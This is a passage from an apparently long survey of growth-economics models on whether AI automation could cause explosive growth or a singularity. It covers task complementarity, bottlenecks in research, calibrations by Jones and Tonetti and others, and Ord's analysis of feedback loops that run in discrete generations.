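Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth remains possible with θ below one if automation is fast enough. The ratio of unautomated to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, has to fall at least 1−θ times as fast as AI labour per person rises (Corollary 4).

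The reason becomes clear from how the formula for effective labour divides income between AI and people. If each earns what its last unit adds, then

AI's income / people's income = (f/(1−f))^(1/θ) × (N/L)^(−(1−θ)/θ)

The second factor represents Baumol's cost disease. As AI labour becomes more plentiful, it becomes so much cheaper that its share of income falls. Automation raises the first factor. The two effects cancel when f/(1−f) rises exactly 1−θ times as fast as N/L. At this speed, effective labour grows at the rate

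f g_N + (1−f) g_L

where g_N and g_L are the growth rates of AI labour and human labour. This is the same growth rate as with θ = 1, so the explosion condition from the unit-elasticity model applies again.

With θ = 0.5 and AI labour per person growing by 40 percent a year, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has to fall by 20 percent a year. (These are continuously compounded rates.) If AI starts with 20 percent of the tasks, it has to do 65 percent after ten years, 93 percent after twenty and 99 percent after thirty. Stronger complementarity requires faster automation. The ratio would have to fall by 32 percent a year if θ were 0.2, but by only 8 percent if θ were 0.8.

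These speeds apply while AI labour grows at a constant rate. Near a singularity, the growth rate of AI labour rises without bound, so the required speed of automation does too. Suppose AI labour per person rises like 1/(t*−t)², where t* is again the date of the singularity. With θ = 0.5, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks must then shrink in proportion to the time left and reach zero at t*, so AI must be able to do every task by then.

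A single task that AI can never do therefore eventually stops the explosion, although this may take a long time. If that task has a weight of 0.1 percent and θ is 0.5, effective labour can still rise a millionfold. By then, the physical limits discussed earlier may matter more than the unautomated task.

Growth can sometimes explode even when automation is slower than Corollary 4 requires, because the ceiling rises as AI takes over tasks. In Tadepalli's model, better software also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Suppose that θ = 0.5, and that 1 percent better software supplies 1 percent more AI labour and shrinks the human-only share by 0.45 percent, less than the 0.5 percent that Corollary 4 would require. The ceiling then rises by 0.9 percent, and research input eventually does too. If r is 1.2, software improves by a further 1.08 percent, so growth explodes.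 If the share shrinks by only 0.4 percent, the further improvement is 0.96 percent, and progress slows down.

Automation might keep up because Baumol's cost disease makes it more profitable. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation can't stop partway when tasks are complements. If it did, human labour would become more and more expensive relative to capital until using machines for the next task was cheaper. This argument depends on machines being able to do every remaining task at some cost, which sceptics doubt. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which the pace of automation depends on growth itself, support a more cautious conclusion.

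### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses the same kind of model to calculate how much AI could speed up a single research field. (He co-wrote the chapter by Aghion and colleagues and is a different person from Charles Jones, whose growth models appeared earlier.) In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

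If machines become infinitely productive and also take over a share x of the tasks that people do now, the speed of progress rises by a factor of

[(1−x)(1−s)]^(−1/(1−θ))

where s is the share of the research budget that goes to machines at the start. In the United States and other rich countries, salaries make up about two thirds of research spending, so Benjamin Jones sets s to one third. The table gives results for θ = 0.5. The third row also assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks.

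| Change in research | Speed of progress multiplies by |
|---|---|
| Infinite productivity at half of what machines do now | 1.44 |
| Infinite productivity at everything machines do now | 2.25 |
| Machines no better than today's take over every human task | 2.25 |
| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

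The first row allows for the many research machines that intelligence doesn't improve, such as telescopes and centrifuges. In the third row, no human bottleneck remains, but progress only slightly more than doubles because the machines are no more productive than before.

A tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over at least about half of human research tasks, however well they perform them. If they take over 60 percent, they must also become about 100 times as productive, while at 80 percent about ten times is enough. Benjamin Jones concludes that a data centre full of artificial geniuses would transform research only if they could do most of the work. That seems more likely in mathematics or software than in drug development, which depends on experiments.

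The multiples describe the immediate effect of a given improvement in AI, before ideas get harder to find. They also leave out any feedback from faster research to better AI. They therefore don't rule out an explosion, but they show that better AI adds little to research unless it also takes over more tasks.

Faster progress in some fields may also do little for the whole economy. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because the results of different fields are complements too. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 1 to 10 percent a year in industries that account for half of all spending. With θ = 0.5, the economy grows by 5.5 percent a year at first but by only about 1.9 percent after 50 years, because those industries' products become cheaper and their share of spending falls.

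All of this depends on θ being well below one in research. The main evidence comes from earlier work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found complementarity in every field, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. (The paper reports this as −1, because it uses θ for the exponent written here as (θ−1)/θ.) But they studied how team members complement one another, and researchers and machines may be different.

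Benjamin Jones also argues from experience that θ is low. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced anything like that much faster. This is at least as clear evidence that the automated share is small as that θ is low. If regressions make up 2 percent of research, a billionfold improvement in them speeds up progress by 51 percent at θ = 1 and by 4 percent at θ = 0.5, and neither would look dramatic.

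### Very fast growth for a limited time

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same ceiling. They distinguish between a growth effect, which lasts, and a level effect, which raises output once. If the level effect is large and happens quickly, output can grow very fast before growth returns to normal. Like Davidson, they call growth explosive if it exceeds 30 percent a year.

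In their main example, θ = 0.5 and 90 percent of tasks are automated, so output can rise 100-fold. Output grows by an average of 58 percent a year if this takes ten years, but by less than 10 percent a year if it takes 50. Average growth exceeds 30 percent a year only if the increase happens within about 17 years.

They think only an elasticity below about one third would prevent a massive increase. Even at one third, the ceiling would be 32 times the original level. At zero, it would still be ten times the original level, because everyone could work on the remaining tenth of the tasks.

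But workers would first have to move to those tasks. If nobody changed jobs, the 100-fold increase in the main example would be only tenfold. Retraining most of the workforce takes time, which makes an increase within 17 years harder.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge three weaknesses. First, the calculation assumes practically unlimited AI labour. If AI added only nine times as much labour as people supply, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation. At the time of writing, they estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, though such a figure soon goes out of date when computing capacity more than triples every year. Second, they had no good way to estimate what share of tasks AI would take over. Third, the change might take a long time. They consider this argument for explosive growth less robust than the ones based on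 feedback loops.

The disagreement with Benjamin Jones is mostly about how many tasks AI will take over, and how quickly. Both sides use a θ of about 0.5 and find that automating 90 percent of tasks could increase output up to 100-fold and the speed of research up to 225-fold.

### Estimates of θ

The best-measured elasticity is between capital and labour in the US economy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 from work by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. The ceiling varies enormously within these ranges.

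| θ | Ceiling with half of tasks automated | Ceiling with 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3.5 times | 66 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.87 | 207 times | 49 million times |

At θ = 0.87, an economy could behave for a long time almost as if θ were one, before the remaining human tasks held it back.

These estimates may not apply to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* notes that Oberfield and Raval studied traditional capital. The elasticity between capital and labour can also be higher than the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms buy more machines for tasks they have already automated and also automate more tasks. An estimate that includes both responses overstates how easily one task can replace another.

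The computing power needed for experiments is a second possible bottleneck in AI research. Automating human work can't remove it, because chips are the scarce input. Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress alone could cause an explosion if the number of chips is fixed. If experiments and cognitive work are substitutes, the condition is r_S > 1, without the extra factor that applies in the Cobb-Douglas case. If they are complements, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because software progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

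To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu compared computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased computing power per employee more than proportionally. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that computing power and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

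Their second model assumes that researchers need to run experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models. Because these AI models have grown very quickly, the cost of each experiment has risen faster than wages, even though chips have become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more cognitive work would be useless without more experiments.

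The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume that research always uses a third as much as training. In the second model, this keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the data contain no direct information about the effect of changing it. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments, which is where the two models differ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate for AI research, but that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy.

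Better experiments might help less than one would hope. Suppose a company spends equal amounts on researchers and computing power, then doubles only the number of researchers. Research output rises by 33 percent if θ is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 46 percent if it is 2. Differences this small would be hard to measure. With 100 times as many researchers and the same computing power, output would be about 2, 10 or 30 times as high. The elasticity matters most for changes far larger than any company could test, and it might not stay constant over such a range.

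### When tasks are substitutes

If θ is above one, human work is no longer essential. When AI labour N is plentiful, effective labour approaches f^(1/(θ−1)) N, regardless of the number of people. For θ = 2 and f = 0.1, this limit is a tenth of N. The economy then behaves as though AI did all the work, so the condition for an explosion is the same as under full automation, even though f never rises.

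Aghion and colleagues point out that if capital and researchers were substitutes, ordinary investment would be enough to cause explosive growth under fairly general conditions, without any further automation. They give this as one reason to concentrate on elasticities of substitution below one. This is a good reason when modeling past machines, but AI could be a better substitute for researchers than those machines were.

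Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, find a different kind of singularity, in which prices fall to zero at a finite level of productivity. In one of their examples, two industries use labour and each other's products, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.5. As both industries become more productive, they replace labour with each other's products. Once productivity has risen by 67 percent in both, they no longer need labour. Ordinary productivity growth of 2 percent a year would reach that point in about 26 years. With an elasticity below one, a large enough fall in productivity can make prices infinite. Nakano and Nishimura trace both results to the production function, which allows one input to replace another without limit.

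## Models in which growth sets the pace of automation

Whether automation can keep up with growth depends on what drives automation. The growth conditions so far assumed that the automated share was fixed or rose at a speed the modeller chose. Jones and Tonetti instead derive the share from firms' costs. Growth improves machines and raises wages, and both give firms a reason to automate more tasks.

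### When a firm switches to machines

In their model, a firm uses machines for a task if a dollar spent on machines gets at least as much of it done as a dollar spent on wages. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 30 forms in that time, and a machine costs $5 an hour. The firm keeps the clerk until the machine can process five forms an hour. If the machine never gets beyond three forms an hour, the firm still switches to it once the clerk's wage reaches $50 an hour. Rising wages can therefore lead firms to automate a task even if machines never get better at it.

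When the machine reaches five forms an hour, a form costs $1 with either the machine or the clerk, so switching doesn't make the firm more productive. The firm gains later, as the machine improves. If it improves by 5 percent a year, the cost of a form halves in about 14 years, whereas the clerk might never have become any faster. Jones and Tonetti therefore find that automation contributed nothing to past growth if they count only the moment of switching, but a very large amount if they count what the machines did later.

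### Past growth and the tasks behind it

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour can't explain. In this model, it grows at the rate

z + q_L + α(q_K − q_L)

where q_K is how fast machines improve at the tasks they do, q_L is how fast people improve at theirs, z covers all other improvements, and α is again capital's share of income. Machines' lead over people, q_K − q_L, counts only in proportion to α.

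In US private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and α averaged 0.35. Labour became 2.3 percent more effective each year, as if the number of workers had grown that much faster. Steady automation alone can produce such a gain, as in the earlier example with a fixed number of researchers. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the gain is x/(1−θ). Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7 percent and set θ to 0.3, which gives 2.4 percent. This is more than the 2.3 percent, so z + q_L is at most about −0.1. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

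These figures are limits, because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate tasks whose labour costs are at least average. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

They also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same speed but never taken over another task. The last column of the table shows the least productivity growth each sector would have lost.

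| Sector and period | Human tasks automated per year | Productivity growth per year | Machines' lead per year | Growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
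| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The 87 percent comes from Baumol's cost disease. With automation frozen in 1950, better machines would have made the automated tasks so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements to those machines would then have added almost nothing. Most other sectors lose less, partly because their freeze starts only in 1987. The calculation is somewhat artificial, since companies would have put less research into machines they could not use for new tasks.

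### How far to trust the ChatGPT measure

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector that people could in principle do and already did in 1950. They then asked it to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in a series of years, and averaged the estimates with equal weights. For private business, the automated share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

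They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to refine the instructions and repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. Their printed instructions for the car industry still include the phrase "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", apparently left over from the query on agriculture. This mistake may not have affected the answers, but nobody has yet compared them with a list that people compiled.

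The main result depends heavily on this measure. Jones and Tonetti report that if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. An error of that size seems plausible. The rate would be about half as high if the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 64 percent in 2023, rather than to 81 percent. The choice of θ matters too. The growth lost in private business is 57 percent of actual growth with θ = 0.1 and 134 percent with θ = 0.5.

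Some evidence for automation doesn't come from ChatGPT. Official data imply that capital became 1.0 percent less effective each year. Alwyn Young had already found this surprising pattern with a different method. Automation can explain it, because spreading capital over more tasks leaves less for each one, but this explanation doesn't determine how fast automation happened.

The evidence that tasks are complements is stronger. Computers' share of income in private business rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. If tasks were substitutes, the share should have risen.

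The estimates have also changed between versions. The January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti estimated that machine productivity grew at least 5 percentage points faster than labour and general productivity combined. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a seminar summary from Markus' Academy, attributed around half of past growth to automation.

### From more output to more automation

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add the ideas production function, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Research input R is a fixed fraction of output, so research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, and automating a task in production also automates it in research.

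New ideas improve both machines and people, but machines much more. Tasks are indexed by i, from 0 for the task that suits machines best to 1 for the one that suits them least. At task i, the productivity of machines is A^(a_K) h(i) and that of people is A^(a_L). The function h(i) falls as i rises and behaves like (1−i)^μ near i = 1, so a higher μ means that the remaining tasks get harder for machines more quickly.

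Applying the firm's switching rule to the next task in line gives the speed of automation. Once most tasks are automated, machines take over a fraction

x = (machines' lead + growth of wages relative to the cost of capital)/μ

of the remaining tasks each year. With a lead of 3.6 percent, wage growth of 2 percent and μ = 3.9, x is 1.4 percent. If research makes both machines and wages grow twice as fast, automation also goes twice as fast.

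The loop gain is

(λ/β) × [a_L + a_K α/(1−α)]

A lasting 1 percent increase in output eventually yields λ/β percent more ideas. The term in brackets converts these ideas into output, including the effect of the extra capital that people accumulate. The long-run capital share, α, is 1/(μ(1−θ)), or about 0.36. It stays constant because firms automate at exactly the speed that Davidson and colleagues require when tasks are complements. Growth can therefore explode even with θ = 0.3.

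(The paper prints μ = 3.46, but its capital share of 0.36 implies a value near 3.9, which it prints for a neighbouring parameter. The two seem to have changed places.)

### Two simulations

The first simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation. It uses the 3.6-point lead of private business, which makes a_K about 4.1, and sets a_L to 0.5. The loop gain is 0.95. Growth of income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent. Growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but this takes an extremely long time, as in the earlier examples just below the threshold.

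Jones and Tonetti run three variants of this simulation. In one, machines have at least some ability at every task, so all tasks are eventually automated and growth explodes. In another, people always perform about 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline between them, the share of tasks performed by people shrinks towards zero. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

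In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. The loop gain is now 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A simple power-law equation with an exponent of 2.06 and the same initial growth would reach infinity in 23 years instead of 40. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to the tasks that are hardest to automate.

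The simulation begins in 2020 with growth at twice its actual rate, so 2060 is better read as 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve like computers.

In the first simulation, the slow acceleration is a more robust result than the absence of an explosion. If capital's long-run share were 0.38 instead of 0.36, with everything else unchanged, the loop gain would be slightly above one, but the next few decades would look almost the same.

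Charles Jones (2026) presented newer simulations in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The first is almost unchanged. In the second, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Jones compared the wait for the last tasks to be automated with the wait for self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005.

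An essay by Jones with the same title makes the general case that growth speeds up only after machines have removed the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the published version. Computers and earlier great inventions did not speed up US growth, and Jones suggests one reason is that the economy may have needed them all just to keep growth from slowing.

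The essay also calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which it takes to be half of all inputs, output would rise by only 19 percent. A formula from Jones and Tonetti gives the same result with θ = 0.2. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(θ/(1−θ))

With s = 0.5, the gain is 19 percent at θ = 0.2 but 100 percent at θ = 0.5. The formula also assumes that the people and machines AI replaces do nothing else. That assumption made a tenfold difference in Erdil and Besiroglu's main example. In Jones and Tonetti's example, with s = 1/3 and θ = 0.3, it limits the rise in output to about 18 percent, compared with 78 percent if the replaced people and machines work equally well at the remaining tasks. Programmers would need time to retrain as electricians, but over several decades the larger figure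 seems closer to the truth.

### Objections to the calibration

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but not the data behind it. The data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn almost any task. Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, including physical work, and that the economy will grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The value of θ would then hardly matter, because the remaining bottlenecks would be inputs like energy, not human labour.

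This is mostly a disagreement about when robots will be able to do general work. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies that they won't until the 2040s or later. The post's earlier date rests on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and on the assumption that physical tasks will follow. That assumption may be right, but a trend in computer tasks is fairly weak evidence about when robots could wire a renovated building, one of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

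Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the January version of the model. The most important objection is to the assumption that every new idea improves machines at all tasks in the same proportion. Companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. This would make machines' abilities more even across tasks and lower μ, which Jones and Tonetti infer from the past. Automation would then speed up where the model predicts the longest delays.

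Coey also points out that the model has only one kind of idea, so better AI software can't speed up AI research in particular, and all research has the low returns of the economy as a whole, with r = 1/3. AI might also change λ and β by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. With r = 0.5, the loop gain in the slow simulation would be 1.4 instead of 0.95.

A further objection is that AI often helps people do a task instead of replacing them. In the model, this would raise a_L, whose value Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection" to fit the low growth of labour productivity in their accounting. If a_L were 1 instead of 0.5, the loop gain would be 1.12.

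Coey's proposal to add digital workers as a separate input matters less. Companies would buy digital workers with investment spending, as they do other machines, so adding them would change the result only if they were better than existing machines at the tasks people still do.

Jones and Tonetti do not seem to have answered either critic in print, but they describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to be a mixture of the two. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and neither critic offers a calibrated alternative.

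### When task complexity has a limit

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, and this limit rises exponentially, as in Moore's law. Growth doesn't affect how fast the limit rises, so the model explains less about the pace of automation than Jones and Tonetti's does, but it shows how the same technical progress can lead to very different outcomes.

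Suppose the limit rises tenfold every two years. If tasks are spread evenly over ten powers of ten, machines take over a tenth of them every two years and do all of them after 20 years. If each further power of ten instead covers only a fifth of the remaining tasks, people still do 11 percent of the tasks after 20 years, and machines never take over all of them. Korinek and Suh call the first distribution bounded and the second unbounded. A bounded distribution seems natural for cognitive work, because the brain can do only a finite amount of computation. An unbounded one could also represent tasks that society decides to leave to people, such as those of judges and priests.

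Their simulations use θ = 0.5 and leave general technology constant. With an unbounded distribution and 1 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. With a bounded distribution, automation finishes after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in another, a range they take from a forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Growth then settles at 18 percent a year. This growth is only exponential because capital can reproduce itself but technology doesn't improve.

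Wages collapse before automation is complete. Once there is less capital per automated task than labour per human task, some people must do work that machines can also do, and their pay falls to the cost of renting a machine for the same work. With ten units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks.

Proposition 11 adds research. Let f_R be the automated share of research tasks and f_Y that of goods production. Both rise with the same limit on complexity, though research tasks may be harder on average. Technology and output become infinite at a finite date once

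f_R/((1−f_Y)β) > 1

This is the loop gain of the two-stock model, with f_R in place of γ and f_Y in place of α, but here it rises over time and eventually crosses one. With β = 3 and equal shares, it reaches one when 75 percent of tasks are automated. If machines start with 60 percent of the tasks and take over 1 percent of the rest each year, they reach 75 percent after 47 years.

In Proposition 11, growth can explode while people still do a quarter of the work, even with an unbounded distribution of task complexity. Korinek and Suh prove this only for θ = 1, although they treat tasks as complements everywhere else. They also assume constant saving, a constant division of capital between goods and research, a fixed number of workers and no depreciation. With θ below one and an unbounded distribution, the human tasks would impose a ceiling that rises only at a constant rate, so there would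 be no singularity. Task complexity therefore matters most when θ is below one, which the proposition doesn't cover.

### When production generates the data

In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines improve at a task through data, which accumulate as a by-product of doing the task and, unlike machines, don't wear out. A company that handles more insurance claims, for example, collects more examples for training its AI. Better AI makes the task cheaper, so people buy more of it, which produces more data.

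This loop might concentrate all progress in a few tasks and leave the others to people. Suppose machine productivity at a task is proportional to its data raised to the power η. A task with twice the data then costs 1/2^η as much, and demand for it is 2^(ηθ) times as high. If η = θ = 0.5, demand is 19 percent higher, so the task adds only 19 percent more data per year to a stock twice as large, and tasks with less data catch up. If η = 1 and θ = 1.5, demand is 2.8 times as high, so the task with more data pulls further ahead.

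Machines eventually do almost everything if θ ≤ 1/η, but the economy can remain partly automated forever if θ is higher. Complementarity slows growth in the other models, but here it helps automation because it forces the economy to keep performing the tasks that machines are bad at, which generates more data on them.

Data can also spill over from one task to another. If a chain of such spillovers connects every task to every other, full automation follows for any θ and η. Automation may still take a long time to spread from data-rich industries to the rest of the economy.

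If the amount of capital is fixed, automation is slow in the long run, because the human share of tasks falls as a power of time rather than exponentially. If the share is proportional to 1/t, for example, it halves between years 10 and 20, but the next halving takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40.

Capital accumulation changes this completely. Proposition 7 finds that growth then explodes at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, additional data help less and less, and capital wears out quickly. A simplified version, in which machines already do nearly everything, shows why. Let D be the stock of data:

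Y = D^η K

dK/dt = sY − δK and dD/dt = Y

Data keep accumulating, so output per unit of capital rises until saving far exceeds depreciation. From then on, capital and data grow roughly in proportion, and capital follows the power-law equation with an exponent of 1+η, which is above one for any positive η.

The date of the explosion depends on η. If the simplified economy is growing by 10 percent a year, output becomes infinite in about 20 years with η = 0.5 and 100 years with η = 0.1. The explosion also requires that machine productivity keep rising as a roughly constant power of the amount of data. If machine productivity levelled off, growth would settle at a constant rate, as in Korinek and Suh's bounded scenarios.

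### Computing power as the driver

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) ties automation to investment in computing power. As in Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computation they require, but in GATE this is the computation used to train an AI system. Better algorithms count as additional computation. The economy spends part of its output on chips and on research into hardware and software, which allows larger training runs and so lets AI do more tasks. Running the trained systems also takes chips, so a task that AI can do isn't necessarily automated everywhere. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the models in which automating goods and research can lead to explosive growth.

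### What it takes to automate the last tasks

When tasks are complements, whether growth can explode depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Each model requires a different assumption about those tasks for automation to finish in finite time.

| Model | What drives automation | What has to hold for the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Better machines and higher wages | Machines have at least some ability at every task |
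| Korinek and Suh | Computing progress from outside the model | They need only a finite amount of computation |
| *Data-Driven Automation* | Data from production, with growing capital | More data always improve machines at them |
| GATE | Investment in chips and research | The economy can afford the computation they need |

Jones and Tonetti's assumption may look the weakest, because rising wages can make up for very poor machines. Suppose a dollar spent on machines gets only a thousandth as much of a task done as a dollar spent on wages. If machines' productivity at the task grows 3.6 percent a year faster than people's, and wages rise by 2 percent a year relative to the cost of capital, firms will still automate the task after about 120 years. But they will never automate a task that machines can't do at all.

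The loop gain can make up for even that, provided machines' ability falls to zero only at the last task. In the computer-industry simulation, growth still explodes, and the human share of tasks reaches zero because output becomes infinite, not the other way round. But if machines cannot do some group of essential tasks, however small, there is no singularity.

Some tasks may belong to such a group by definition. Korinek and Suh call jobs "nostalgic" if people want a human to do them even when a machine could. If a defendant insists on a human judge, the task can't be automated, however much computation or data is available. Such jobs would limit growth only if they were essential to producing other things, which is more plausible for judges than for professional athletes.

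## Time lags and limits on parallel research

Tasks take time even when machines can do all of them. The explosion conditions so far assume that better technology speeds up research immediately, and that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Capital takes time to build up in some of the models, but none of them sets a minimum time for better technology to speed up research and lead to further improvements. With such a minimum, growth can still accelerate without bound, but technology no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. A limit on parallel research can matter more, because it can stop the acceleration.

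### Feedback in steps

Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one trip around a feedback loop takes. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the program that runs it, in seconds. A better training method takes months to produce a better AI model, and a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades.

Ord compares such feedback loops to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the noise gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each increase has to travel back to the microphone before the loudspeaker can amplify it again. A continuous equation describes the noise well enough because steps this short are hard to hear, but the steps are harder to ignore in a model where each one lasts months.

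Suppose every generation takes one year and raises technology from A to A + F(A), where F is any function. By any date, only finitely many generations have passed and each has added a finite amount, so technology is still finite, however fast F rises.

If F(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one year under the continuous equation dA/dt = A². In yearly steps, A is instead 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten years it has 209 digits. The number of digits roughly doubles every year, which is double-exponential growth.

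With shorter steps, the two versions are closer, and for most practical purposes the explosion is only delayed. If each generation takes a tenth of a year and adds a tenth as much, A in the stepped version is only about 6 when the continuous equation reaches infinity. It passes 16,000 half a year later and is around 70 trillion about ten weeks after that.

Doubling time can fall towards zero while generation time stays fixed. In the example with yearly steps, generation time is always one year, but A doubles about every 34 days on average during the fifth year and every 17 days during the sixth. Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of superexponential growth, but not of a coming singularity.

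A fixed delay has the same effect on the software-only loop, in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Suppose the number of AI researchers stays constant during a generation, in proportion to the level of software at its start. The ideas production function then gives

A_(n+1)^β = A_n^β + c A_n^λ

where A_n is the level of software after n generations and c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, the last term eventually dominates, and A_(n+1) is roughly proportional to A_n^(λ/β), or A_n^r. Each generation then multiplies the logarithm of A by about r. With r = 1.2, for example, the number of digits in A grows by 20 percent per generation.

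If r = 1, each generation improves software by the same percentage, and if r < 1, the percentage falls towards zero. The delay therefore leaves the threshold at r = 1 but turns a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion.

### When generations get shorter

A singularity is possible again if the generations themselves get shorter. Let T_n be the length of generation n and ΔA_n the amount it adds to technology. Ord proves that technology becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

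T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite.

Technology grows past every level in a finite period if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and if the gains have a finite sum, technology never rises above a certain level, however many generations there are.

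Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over the research that makes this happen. After the next doubling, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

In the model, computers become infinitely fast after four years. If the researchers sped up continuously instead of only at the end of each doubling, this would take 2.9 years, so speeding up in steps delays the singularity by about 13 months but doesn't prevent it. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which could delay the singularity further or prevent it.

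Hans Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require speed to double with each generation of computers. If generation n is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take 3.3 years. If generation n is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit. In that case, speed grows exponentially, reaching about 1,000 times the original after 15 years and a million times after 29. A speed of n log n is also too low for a singularity, but n(log n)² is enough.

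In these models, growth accelerates because faster computers make each researcher faster. Software that only lets more researchers run at the same speed may not shorten a generation at all, because having ten times as many researchers doesn't cut a three-month training run to nine days.

Ord uses two extreme cases to show how sharply the theorem divides growth with a singularity from growth without one. In one, generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The generation times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, even though A passes 10^600 in just over two years if it starts at 1.

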